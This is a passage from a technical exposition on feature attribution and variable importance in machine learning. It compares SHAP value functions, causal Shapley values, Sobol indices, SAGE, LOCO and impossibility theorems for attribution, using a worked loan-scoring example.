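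Analysts also have to decide which features to include. With conditional draws, A's income gets a SHAP value of 1 if we leave out x4, 0.5 if we include it, and 1/3 if we add another copy of income. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to redundant features as a basic problem. With independent draws, adding copies that the formula ignores doesn't change income's SHAP value.

### True to the model or true to the data

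*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that independent draws suit questions about a particular model and conditional draws suit questions about the data, so neither rule is right in general.

SHAP values can depend on whether absent features are drawn independently of the known features or conditionally on them. For example, suppose the model is f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, the input is (1, 1, 1), and each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Independent draws give x1, x2 and x3 SHAP values of 1, 2 and 3, however the features are correlated. Now suppose we use conditional draws, x2 and x3 have correlation ρ, and x1 is independent of both. If we learn x2 = 1 first, our expectation of x3 rises to ρ, so x2 gets 2 + 3ρ. If we learn x3 = 1 first, x2 gets only 2 − 2ρ. The average is 2 + ρ/2, and the same calculation gives x3 a value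 of 3 − ρ/2. As the correlation approaches 1, both values approach 2.5, even though the model's weights are 2 and 3.

In their first application, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from independent draws. This supports their view that an applicant who wants a better score needs values that are true to the model. But the test changed each feature while holding the others fixed, and SHAP values from independent draws measure the effect of that kind of change. In a linear model, these values equal the effect of moving each feature to its average, so a good result was almost guaranteed. Real applicants may be unable to change one feature without changing others.

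The second application was a search for genes that influence a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to put weight on one gene in a correlated group and none on the rest. Conditional draws spread credit across the group, and ranking genes by that credit recovered more of the 40 than independent draws did. However, they also found that with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated genes, independent draws reflected the correlations better. A biologist may therefore do better to change the model than the value function.

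Frye and colleagues give a mathematical reason why conditional values describe the data. If a classifier's predicted probability matches the true probability of the outcome given all the features, averaging it over the absent features gives the true probability given only the present ones:

v(S) = P(y | xS).

The SHAP values then measure how informative each feature is about the outcome, and any other perfect classifier would have the same values. To check this, Frye and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features in a drug-use survey. They divided the accuracy of these models among the features, and the resulting values agreed with the conditional values from a single model. A conditional value can therefore support a claim about association in the data if the model predicts well.

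### Causal Shapley values

Some explanations need to distinguish causes from correlates in the world. Like Janzing and colleagues, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) use "do" in *Causal Shapley Values*, but they apply it to the real features instead of the program's input fields, so a feature's effects on other features count too.

Their example is a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, although season is also on the list of features. Suppose that each degree adds 10 rentals, and that the average temperature is 10°C over the year, 4°C in winter and 14°C in autumn. For two 13°C days, one in winter and one in autumn, the model predicts 30 rentals above average.

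| Rule | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Causal | −30 | 60 | 20 | 10 |

Independent draws give both days the same explanation, while the causal values reflect that 13°C is warm for winter and slightly cool for autumn. Heskes and colleagues think the causal explanations are closer to how people explain events, since people compare what happened with what would have been normal in the circumstances.

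They also divide each value into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the average prediction when a feature takes its actual value and the distribution of the absent features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response to the feature's value. In the bike example, the season has only an indirect effect, through temperature, and the temperature has only a direct one. Independent draws leave out indirect effects, so a root cause that affects the prediction only through other features gets a value of zero.

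Conditional draws would give the same numbers as the causal rule here, but not if we swapped the features' roles. Suppose a model takes season and temperature as inputs but uses only season to predict hotel bookings. Temperature is correlated with season, so conditional draws give it credit. Heating the air would not change the season, so temperature's causal value is zero. An unused feature's causal value is also zero if it is correlated with the used feature only because an unmeasured factor influences both. The data alone may not be enough to distinguish these situations, so an analyst needs outside knowledge. Heskes and colleagues provide a method that works with a partial causal ordering of the features instead of a complete causal model.

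A related proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. On the winter day, combining it with the causal rule would give −60 to the season and 90 to the temperature. This fits the idea that people blame the root cause first, but it violates the symmetry axiom. Heskes and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the exclusive-or of two independent inputs. When the output is 1, each input has an ordinary SHAP value of 1/4. If we declare that the first input precedes the second, even with a causal effect of zero strength, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2.

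### Claims about causes in the world

Causal Shapley values still explain the model's prediction, not the event it predicts. Suppose a model uses body temperature as a feature to predict whether a patient has an infection. A drug that brings down the fever would lower the predicted probability without curing the infection. All four value functions can give body temperature a large SHAP value because the model depends on it.

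*Null importance* defines a feature as causally irrelevant to an outcome Y if the distribution of Y under do(Xj = xj) is the same for every value xj. By this definition, the fever could be irrelevant to the infection even though it is one of its best predictors.

To read a causal Shapley value as a claim about the outcome, we would need a causal model of both the features and the outcome. The outcome must not cause any of the features (in the infection example, it does), and no unmeasured factor may influence both the features and the outcome. The model f must also give the correct average outcome for each combination of features, including combinations that an intervention would make more common. Good predictions on held-out data do not show that these conditions hold. A randomised experiment that changes a feature and measures the outcome can avoid most of these assumptions, but then we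 do not need SHAP values to show that the feature has an effect.

### What the software computes

Kernel SHAP fills in absent features with values drawn from a background dataset, independently of the features that are present, although Lundberg and Lee's paper defines SHAP values with conditional expectations. For decision trees, the software offers two methods. The interventional method also draws values independently from a background dataset. The path-dependent method needs no background dataset. Where a tree tests an absent feature, this method follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way.

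The path-dependent method was meant to approximate conditional draws, but it gives no credit to a feature that no tree tests. A's second income record would get zero if every tree tested the first record instead, and a positive value if some trees tested the second. In their drug-use data, Frye and colleagues found that Tree SHAP values roughly followed those from independent draws, not conditional ones.

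The defaults have changed over time and differ between packages. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that SHAP's tree explainer had switched to the approach they favoured. According to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), the interventional method was the default whenever the user supplied a reference dataset. The SHAP community documentation gives the same rule and lists the path-dependent method as the default otherwise. The official SHAP documentation now lists the default as "auto", which leaves the choice to the software. The separate package shapiq defaults to the path-dependent method. Two analysts who accept the default settings can therefore compute different quantities for the same model and both report them as SHAP values. Naming the method and the reference dataset would remove the ambiguity.

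The practical effect of this choice depends on the data. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions on five datasets from areas such as credit, health and fraud, using the same estimation procedure throughout. The versions formed groups with similar feature rankings, and the ranking from a baseline of zeros did not match those from versions that draw on the data. The study left out causal versions, which need assumptions or extra models that are rarely practical in fast commercial systems.

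## Rankings over a dataset, and the senses of "important" behind them

### From local scores to a bar chart

In many published papers, the bar chart labelled "feature importance" ranks features by their mean absolute SHAP value over the dataset. The bar for feature i has length E|φi(X)|.

In the loan example, with absent features drawn independently, applicants with incomes of 2, 4, 6 and 8 have SHAP values of −2, 0, 1 and 1 for income. Their average absolute value is (2 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. The SHAP values for the job depend on whether the applicant also has savings, and so do the slopes.

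| Job | Savings | SHAP value of the job | Slope for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.75 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The four cases are equally common, so the job has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5. Savings play the same role in the formula and also get 0.5. Income therefore comes first in the chart, with a bar twice as long as each of the other two.

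We can average the absolute slopes in the same way. The income slope is 1 for the two lower incomes and 0 for the two higher ones, so its mean is 0.5. The job and savings slopes each average 1, so income now ranks last.

| | Income | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute slope | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean absolute slope, in standard deviations | 1.12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

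Standardising the slopes brings income back to the top in the last row, so the reversal comes from the units. Standardising would not remove every disagreement between the two scores, because saturation and interactions also affect them differently.

*Average Predictive Comparisons for Models* suggests a weighted average to summarise effects that vary from input to input. It uses the term "predictive comparison" to emphasise that the average describes the model and is not necessarily a causal effect.

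Averaging absolute values also breaks completeness. The three SHAP bars add up to 2, but the scores differ from their mean by only about 1.19 points on average. The bars also depend on the applicants. If every applicant had an income of 6 or 8, everyone's capped income would be 5, and the income bar would be zero even though the lender's formula had not changed.

### Short bars and discarded features

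Many researchers use the chart to decide which features to drop. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, asked whether a bar of length zero justifies dropping a feature. They count a feature as safe to discard if any two inputs in the data that agree on all the other features have the same output. They used a linear program to build a function on a ring-shaped set of points. One feature of this function has a SHAP value of zero at every point, even though the output depends on it.

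A smaller example is easy to check by hand. Let x1 and x2 each take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, arranged in a circle so that 0 follows 3. In the data, x2 always equals either x1 or the next number round the circle, and these eight pairs are equally common. On these pairs, the model outputs 1 if x1 is even and −1 if x1 is odd. On the eight pairs that never occur, it outputs −3 if x1 is even and 3 if x1 is odd.

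For an input from the data with an even x1, our guess starts at the average output, 0. If we learn x1 first, the average output over independently drawn values of x2 is (1 + 1 − 3 − 3)/4 = −1, so the guess falls by 1. If we learn x2 first, the guess stays at 0, and learning x1 then raises it to 1. The two changes from learning x1 cancel. The same happens with the signs reversed when x1 is odd, so x1 has a bar of length zero. But the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 1) both occur in the data, with outputs 1 and −1, and we couldn't tell them apart without x1.

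As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the dataset separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. The shuffled data include all sixteen pairs, and x1 gets a bar of length 1. They prove that a feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point of this larger set exactly when the model's output on the set doesn't depend on it. They also show that a small average limits how much the outputs can change if we discard the feature. This second result holds for the numbers that Kernel SHAP returns, even if they approximate the true SHAP values badly.

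The shuffled chart can make a feature look more useful than it is. If the lender adds the fraud rule that deducts points when the first income record exceeds the second, shuffling creates many applicants with mismatched records. The second record then gets a positive bar, although no real applicant's score depends on it once the first record is known. A short bar in the shuffled chart is therefore good evidence that a feature can be removed, but a long bar is weaker evidence that the feature is needed.

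### Shares of the variance

We can also rank features by how much of the variation in the model's output comes from each one, instead of averaging local scores. The loan scores have a variance of 2.25. Capped income contributes 1.5 of this, and the bonus for having both a job and savings contributes 0.75. The 0.75 is harder to divide between job and savings because it involves an interaction.

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, treat the interaction in two ways. The first-order index counts only what a feature does on its own,

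Si = Var(E[f(X) | Xi]) / Var(f(X)),

and the total index counts everything the feature takes part in,

Ti = E[Var(f(X) | X−i)] / Var(f(X)),

where X−i means all the features except i. To find the total index, we fix the other features, measure the variance that remains and average it over their possible values.

*Shapley effects* divide the variance with Shapley's formula. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, credit the idea to the statistician Art Owen. The worth of a coalition is the variance explained by its features,

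v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | XS]).

In the loan example, knowing only the job explains 0.25 of the variance, knowing only the savings explains 0.25, and knowing both explains 0.75, of which 0.25 comes from the interaction. If we leave out the second income record for now, the three measures give the following amounts before division by the total variance.

| | Income | Job | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
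| First-order | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Shapley effect | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 2.25 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The first-order amounts leave out the interaction, the total amounts count it twice, and the Shapley effects split it equally, so only the Shapley effects add up to 2.25.

Borgonovo and colleagues arrange the value functions in a hierarchy from local to global and show how the levels are connected. If we subtract the average prediction from the conditional expectation for one applicant, square the difference and average over all applicants, we get the value function for Shapley effects. Averaging the squared SHAP values gives a different result. The job's Shapley effect is 0.375, but its SHAP values have a mean square of 0.3125, because each SHAP value contains half of the interaction term, and squaring turns the half into a quarter.

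They also point out that the features that matter most for one policyholder's premium can differ from those that matter most across the insurer's whole portfolio. The policyholder and a regulator may therefore need different levels of the hierarchy.

When features are independent, the Shapley effect is at least the first-order amount and at most the total amount. If we put the second income record back, this order reverses. Either record alone explains 1.5 of the variance, so each has a first-order amount of 1.5. But once we fix one record, the other cannot vary, so each has a total amount of zero. The Shapley effects are 0.75 each.

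### Slopes and the total index

The mean squared slope, E[(∂f/∂xi)²], is one of the *derivative-based global sensitivity measures* used alongside Sobol indices. Unlike the mean absolute slope of a single ranking, it has a proven link to the variance:

Ti ≤ Ci · E[(∂f/∂xi)²] / Var(f(X)).

Ci depends only on the distribution of feature i. It is the smallest constant for which the Poincaré inequality, Var(g(Xi)) ≤ Ci · E[g'(Xi)²], holds for every smooth function g. Ci is the variance for a normal distribution and L²/π² for a uniform distribution on an interval of length L.

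The proof takes one step. With all the other features fixed, f is a function of xi alone, so the Poincaré inequality limits its variance. Averaging both sides over the other features gives the bound on Ti. The bound needs three conditions:

- The features are independent, so that fixing the others doesn't change the distribution of feature i.
- As a function of xi, f has no jumps (more precisely, it is absolutely continuous), and its squared slope has a finite mean.
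- The distribution of feature i has a finite Ci, which excludes distributions with gaps.

If income were spread uniformly between 0 and 10, the slope of the capped income would be 1 over half the range and 0 over the other half, so its mean square would be 0.5. The constant would be 100/π², or about 10.1. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit of about 5.07 on the variance due to income. The actual variance is about 2.60.

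The lender's real data violate the third condition, since the only incomes are 2, 4, 6 and 8. A curve could pass through the same four scores and be flat at each of them. Its mean squared slope over the data would be zero, but income would still account for 1.5 of the variance. A decision tree violates the second condition.

When the conditions hold, a feature with a small mean squared slope must account for little of the variance, but a feature with a large one may also account for little. For example, the ripple 0.001·sin(10,000·x1) has a mean squared slope of about 50 but a variance of 0.0000005.

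### Scores of the output and scores of the accuracy

All the scores so far describe the loan formula's output. To find out which features help the lender predict repayment, we need data on repayment and a measure of error.

Suppose the lender rates each borrower's repayment on the same scale as the score, and this outcome, Y, equals the score plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The formula then has a mean squared error of 1, the lowest possible.

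*Permutation importance* shuffles one column of the data, runs the existing model on the shuffled data and records how much the error rises. Shuffling income raises the mean squared error by 3, and shuffling either the job or the savings raises it by 1. Shuffling the second income record changes nothing, because the formula ignores it. As with independent draws, shuffling creates applicants who don't exist. *Conditional permutation importance* avoids this by replacing a feature with a random value drawn from people who match on all the other features.

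*Leave-one-covariate-out* importance, or LOCO, trains a new model without one feature. The rise in error measures what that feature added to the others. Removing both income records would raise the error by 1.5, but when only one is removed, the new model can use the other, so each record scores zero.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) shows that LOCO and conditional permutation importance measure the same quantity under squared error. Let μ(X) = E[Y | X] be the best possible prediction. Leaving out feature j replaces μ(X) with its average given the other features, which adds E[Var(μ(X) | X−j)] to the error. Replacing the feature with a random value drawn given the other features adds twice as much, because the predictions from the original and replacement values both vary around that average. Conditional permutation importance therefore halves the increase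 in error. The quantity both methods measure is the numerator of the total Sobol index for μ.

SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Importance) applies Shapley's formula to the model's error. The worth of a coalition is how much knowing its features reduces the model's expected loss, compared with knowing none. In the loan example, SAGE gives the same values as the Shapley effects, because the loan formula is the best possible predictor. Like SHAP values, SAGE values depend on how we fill in absent features.

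| Rise or reduction in squared error | Income | Job | Savings | Second record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation, halved | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leaving out and retraining | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SAGE, independent draws | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional draws | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

A feature can have a large effect on the output and make the predictions worse. Johnsen, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data*, derive a formula for this in a linear model with independent features. When the error is measured on new data, a feature with coefficient β reduces the squared error by

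2β·Cov(Y, X) − β²·Var(X).

The first term is positive if the model has the right sign for the feature. The second is the error added by the extra variation that the feature brings to the predictions. Suppose the lender adds one point to applications received in even-numbered months and subtracts one from all others, and the month is unrelated to repayment. The month then has a mean absolute SHAP value of 1, the same as income. Its covariance with repayment is 0 and its variance is 1, so its SAGE value is −1. LOCO would give it zero, because the best model makes the same predictions with or without access to the month.

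Johnsen and colleagues also stress that these scores are estimates. They recommend calculating them on data not used in training, because an overfitted model contains relationships that exist only in its training data. Their variant for tree models, sub-SAGE, uses far fewer coalitions, which makes it practical to recompute the score on many resampled datasets and calculate a confidence interval. However, its values no longer add up to the total reduction in loss.

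### Redundant information

The methods in the table disagree most about the two income records. LOCO treats shared information as redundant, and conditional SAGE divides it.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) argues for the first approach. It proposes as a minimal axiom that a feature's importance should be zero exactly when the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Conditional SAGE violates this axiom. In the paper's example, two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.6, and the outcome is a multiple of the first. The second feature is useless once the first is known, but on its own it explains 0.6² = 36% of the variance. Conditional SAGE averages over the orders in which the features can be added, so the second feature gets 36% when it is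 added first and nothing when it is added second, an average of 18%. Reyero Lobo and colleagues worry that scientists would report such a feature as a discovery.

The axiom works less well with perfect copies. Both income records would score zero, yet a lender that dropped both would lose its most useful information. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, but near copies satisfy this assumption and still score close to zero.

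They accept that the right treatment of overlap depends on the goal. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry much of the same information about its price. Someone who wants to know what each measurement adds to the other should give both less credit for this overlap, but someone who wants to know which measurements are useful predictors should not. Du and colleagues similarly consider LOCO suitable for deciding which features to collect, but not for describing which of several correlated inputs carry the signal. For that purpose, they convert the features into independent ones, score those and assign the scores back to the original features.

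### Three senses from regression

Statisticians argued about the same ambiguity in the word "important" long before SHAP. They usually credit Achen's *Interpreting and using regression* (1982) with distinguishing three senses in which a variable in a linear regression can be important.

*Theoretical importance* is how much the outcome changes when the variable increases by one unit, given by the coefficient β. *Level importance* is how much the variable contributes to the average outcome, which Grömping defines as the unstandardised coefficient times the variable's mean. *Dispersion importance* is how much the variable contributes to differences in the outcome between cases.

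In a linear model with independent features, each sense corresponds to scores described above.

| Sense | Quantity in a linear model | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | β | Gradient |
| Level | β·E[X] | Average Gradient×Input or Integrated Gradients, zero baseline |
| Dispersion | β²·Var(X), or \|β\|·E\|X − E[X]\| | Shapley effect, or mean absolute SHAP value |

A feature's level importance and dispersion importance can differ widely. If every applicant earned almost exactly $50,000, income could supply most of the points in every score, giving it high level importance, but its dispersion importance would be close to zero because it would explain almost none of the differences between scores. In the loan example, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives income an average of 4 points, and the job and savings 0.25 each. Income supplies 89% of the average score but 67% of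 the variance.

Dispersion is the most common sense of "important" in practice. Nimon finds that social scientists using regression rely too heavily on beta weights (coefficients for variables measured in standard deviations) and recommends reporting several measures together. Grömping notes that the question of relative importance has a simple and unique answer when the variables are uncorrelated, but that variables in observational data are typically correlated.

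### Five ways not to matter

It is often easier to define precisely when a feature does not matter than when it does. In statistical testing, a null hypothesis states what the absence of an effect would look like. *Null importance* uses this idea to give definitions of when a feature Xj does not matter for an outcome Y.

- **Functional null:** one can write the model f without xj, as with the second income record.
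- **Marginal null:** Xj and Y are statistically independent, so knowing Xj alone tells us nothing about Y.
- **Conditional null:** Xj and Y are independent once we know all the other features.
- **Risk-based null:** the best model without Xj has the same expected loss as the best model with it.
- **Causal null:** setting Xj to a different value never changes the distribution of Y.

If an experimenter assigns Xj at random, the marginal and causal nulls are the same, which is why randomised trials can establish causes. The risk-based and conditional nulls are the same if the class of models is rich enough and the loss function evaluates the whole predicted distribution of Y.

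Both of those last two conditions matter. Let X1 be uniform between −1 and 1, and let X2 and Y both equal X1². Since X1 determines Y, X2 is conditionally null. But if the analyst considers only linear models, removing X2 ruins the predictions, because no linear function of X1 equals X1². Conversely, a feature that affects only the spread of Y is not conditionally null, but it is null for squared error, because the prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean of Y, which the feature doesn't change. The feature is still useful for estimating how uncertain the prediction is.

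*Null importance* applies the same definitions to fairness, where they give different meanings to the question of whether sex matters to a lender's decisions. Demographic parity requires the model's predictions to be independent of sex, which is a marginal null with the prediction in place of Y. Equalised odds requires that independence among people with the same true outcome, which is a conditional null. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing a person's sex, along with everything it influences, would not change the distribution of predictions, which is a causal null. A lender's model can satisfy one of these criteria and violate another, so a single importance score for sex isn't enough to determine whether the model is fair.

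### Exclusive-or, copies and a chain

Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coins, coded 0 or 1, and let Y be their exclusive-or. Given the value of one coin, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each coin is marginally null and screening features one at a time would discard both. Neither coin is conditionally null, because the two together determine Y. For a model that computes the exclusive-or, each coin has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.25, a first-order Sobol index of 0 and a total index of 1.

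Each coin is also causally null by the definition above, because setting it to 0 or 1 leaves the distribution of Y at 50:50. Yet turning over either coin would always change Y. The definition compares whole populations, in which these individual effects cancel.

Now let X1 and X2 be identical and let the model compute Y = ½X1 + ½X2. Both features are conditionally null, because either one alone determines Y, but neither is functionally null, because the formula has a slope of ½ in each. If the model computed Y = X2 instead, X1 would be functionally null, although every prediction on real data would stay the same, as with the lender's two income records.

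The third case is a chain of causes, X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, which *MinShap* works out in full. X1 has variance 1, and each later variable equals the one before it plus independent noise with variance 1, so Y has variance 4. X1 alone explains 1 of this, X2 alone explains 2 and X3 alone explains 3. Once we know X3, X1 and X2 explain nothing more.

| Order | X1 adds | X2 adds | X3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
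| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

X1 gets a Shapley score of 1/3, although it is conditionally null and LOCO would give it zero. The score is positive because it averages over situations where X3 is missing. Someone choosing which variables to measure could drop X1 and X2 without losing predictive accuracy, but someone looking for a place to intervene should keep them, because a change in X1 passes down the chain to Y. Neither could tell from the score whether X1 matters for their purpose.

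### The smallest contribution

*MinShap* replaces the average in Shapley's formula with the minimum. A feature then gets a positive score only if it adds something to every coalition. In the chain, X3 scores 1 and the other two features score 0.

This works if a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set, a condition called *null monotonicity* in the paper. Exclusive-or violates this condition because each coin adds nothing to the empty set, but the two together determine Y. Both coins get a minimum of zero even though Y depends on them.

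The paper is not quite right to claim that null monotonicity holds whenever the outcome does not influence any feature and every statistical independence in the data reflects the causal structure rather than an exact cancellation. Suppose X1 and X3 both influence X2, and only X3 influences Y. X1 alone gives no information about Y, but if we know X2, learning X1 helps us infer X3, and therefore Y. So X1 adds something to the set containing X2 even though it adds nothing to the empty set.

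The method still gives the right answer in this example, because X1 adds nothing once X3 is known. More generally, if the assumptions hold and the causal structure involves only the measured variables, a feature is useful given all the others only if it influences Y directly, and such a feature adds something to every coalition. The method can fail when X3 is not in the dataset. Let X2 = X1 + X3 and Y = X3. Then X2 − X1 predicts Y perfectly, so X1 is essential for correcting X2, but the MinShap score of X1 is zero because X1 predicts nothing alone.

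*Null importance* also compares many of these methods in simulations where the right answers are known. Its main practical advice is to choose the kind of relevance first, then a method that targets it.

### Questions and matching quantities

The final column below gives the answer for the loan example, on the assumption that repayment equals the score plus noise.

| Question | Matching quantity | Loan example |
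|---|---|---|
| Would a slightly higher income raise this score? | Slope at this applicant | A: no. B: yes, by 1 point per $10,000 |
| What would happen to this score without the job? | The model's output with the job changed | A's score would fall from 7 to 5 |
| Why is this score above average? | SHAP values with independent draws | A: income 1, job 0.75, savings 0.75 |
| Why did A score higher than B? | Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, with B as the baseline | Income, 1 point |
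| Which features account for the differences between scores? | Shapley effects | Income 1.5, job and savings 0.375 each |
| Does the formula use this field at all? | Functional null | Second income record: no. The others: yes |
| Does this field alone help to predict repayment? | Marginal null | All four do |
| How much does the current model's accuracy depend on this field? | Permutation importance | Income 3, job and savings 1 each, second record 0 |
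| Could the lender stop collecting this field? | Error after leaving it out and retraining | Either income record, but not both |
| Would changing this feature change repayment? | Causal null, tested by an experiment or with a causal model | The scores and the data above do not determine this |

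## What can be proved about inferences from the scores

Readers often use a score to answer a question that it doesn't match. One study of cancer trials computed Shapley values for the eligibility criteria and concluded that criteria with values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares survival between treatments. The study used an attribution to infer what would happen if the criteria changed. Several groups have tried to prove when such inferences are safe.

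### Reading a score as a hypothesis test

Suppose we know that applicant B's SHAP value for income is 0, and we want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower B's score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with income near B, and the alternative that it falls. A test is any rule that takes the attribution and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. It has two error rates:

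- The false positive rate is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the model satisfies it.
- The false negative rate is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when the model satisfies the alternative.

Each rate is for the model in the class on which the test does worst. A test that ignores the attribution and rejects with probability τ has rates τ and 1 − τ, which add up to 1. A test is better than guessing only if its rates add up to less than 1.

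Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sum is at least 1 if the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. They need only a weak form of linearity, which requires that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, the attribution for a feature is the same as if its function were the whole model.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously near x, and that the baseline or background distribution puts some weight outside the neighbourhood we are asking about. The class of models must be rich enough to combine the behaviours being tested near x with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large networks built from max(0, z) units satisfy this condition.

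### Same attribution, different behaviour

The proof uses models that depend on a single feature. For such a model, linearity and completeness imply that the feature's SHAP value is f(x) minus the average of f. Because this average depends on inputs far from x, we can choose any behaviour near x, then adjust f elsewhere to get any SHAP value we want.

Here are three lenders who score on income alone, with the four incomes equally likely as before.

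| Score | Income 2 | Income 4 | Income 6 | Income 8 | Mean | SHAP value at 4 | Slope at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x1, 5) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 − min(x1, 5) | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| x1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | −1 | 1 |

An applicant with an income of 4 gets the same score and the same SHAP value from the first two lenders, but a higher income would raise one lender's score and lower the other's. A test that rejects the hypothesis "the score rises" with probability p when the SHAP value is 0 has a false positive rate of at least p and a false negative rate of at least 1 − p. The first and third lenders treat all incomes up to $50,000 identically, but their SHAP values differ because they treat higher incomes differently.

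Simple models can have the same problem on average, not only in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues consider f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a follows a standard normal distribution, and compare the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. They state that the signs disagree for between 25% and 50% of these models if the average of xⁿ over the reference inputs is between 1/2 and 1, but the reference inputs also need to average about zero. If n = 2 and the reference inputs are −0.8 and 0.8, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.36a − 1. The signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. If every reference input is 0.8, they disagree only about 2% of the time.

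### Gradients and small neighbourhoods

The gradient at an input x doesn't depend on the model's output far from x. Bilodeau and colleagues compare models whose output hardly changes in a neighbourhood of x with models whose output changes at least twice as much there. They state that a test based on the gradient can separate the two groups without error if the neighbourhood is small enough. Shrinking the neighbourhood doesn't help tests based on SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

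The gradient result is too strong as stated, because it uses the same neighbourhood for every model in a class. In the loan example, an applicant with an income of $51,000 has an income slope of zero, but losing $2,000 would lower the score. However small a neighbourhood we choose, a rich class contains a model that is flat at x but not across the whole neighbourhood. The result holds for any single model that is differentiable at x, because we can choose the neighbourhood to suit that model. It also holds for a class in which there is a limit on how quickly slopes can change.

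### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the theory describes ordinary networks. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three collections of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test inputs. They then changed one feature at a time to 20 values, all within 10% of the feature's range above or below its original value, and recorded the output. For images, they changed only a sample of ten pixels.

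They then used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of a reference set of such tests. They tried 40 cut-offs for the attribution and plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false positives.

The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to the curve for guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but no method did much better on images. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum rather than its average, but the improvement was often too small to make it useful.

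These tests concern the effects of small changes, which gradients are designed to measure. They don't show that SHAP values incorrectly explain why a prediction differs from the average. For images, the software approximated SHAP values by hiding blocks of pixels, so the image results may partly reflect the approximation.

### Asking the model directly

If we have a precise question about the model's behaviour near x, we can change the input and run the model again. Suppose we want to know whether raising a feature by up to δ can change the output by ε or more, and we know that the slope never exceeds L. If the output does change by ε somewhere, it must differ from its starting value over a stretch at least ε/L long. A random query lands in that stretch with probability at least ε/(Lδ), so n queries all miss it with probability at most

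(1 − ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For example, suppose we want to know whether up to $20,000 of extra income can change B's score by half a point, given that the slope is at most one point per $10,000. If it can, each query has at least a one in four chance of revealing the change, so 20 queries all miss it at most 0.3% of the time. If the score never changes, the queries will never falsely show a change.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and extend it to several features that change together, in which case the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Assuming a slope limit of 1, they calculate that for ten pixels that might contain a watermark, about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of the models whose output changes by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%. The impossibility theorem also holds for models with limited slopes, so assuming a slope limit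 does not exempt SHAP or Integrated Gradients from it.

### What the worst case leaves open

Training doesn't pick the worst model in a class, so a typical network might behave better than the theorem's worst case. Knowledge about the model can also make an inference valid. Suppose we know that a model is additive and that income always pushes the score in the same direction, but not which direction. If the highest income in the data has a positive SHAP value, we can then infer that the score rises with income, which we couldn't infer from the SHAP value alone.

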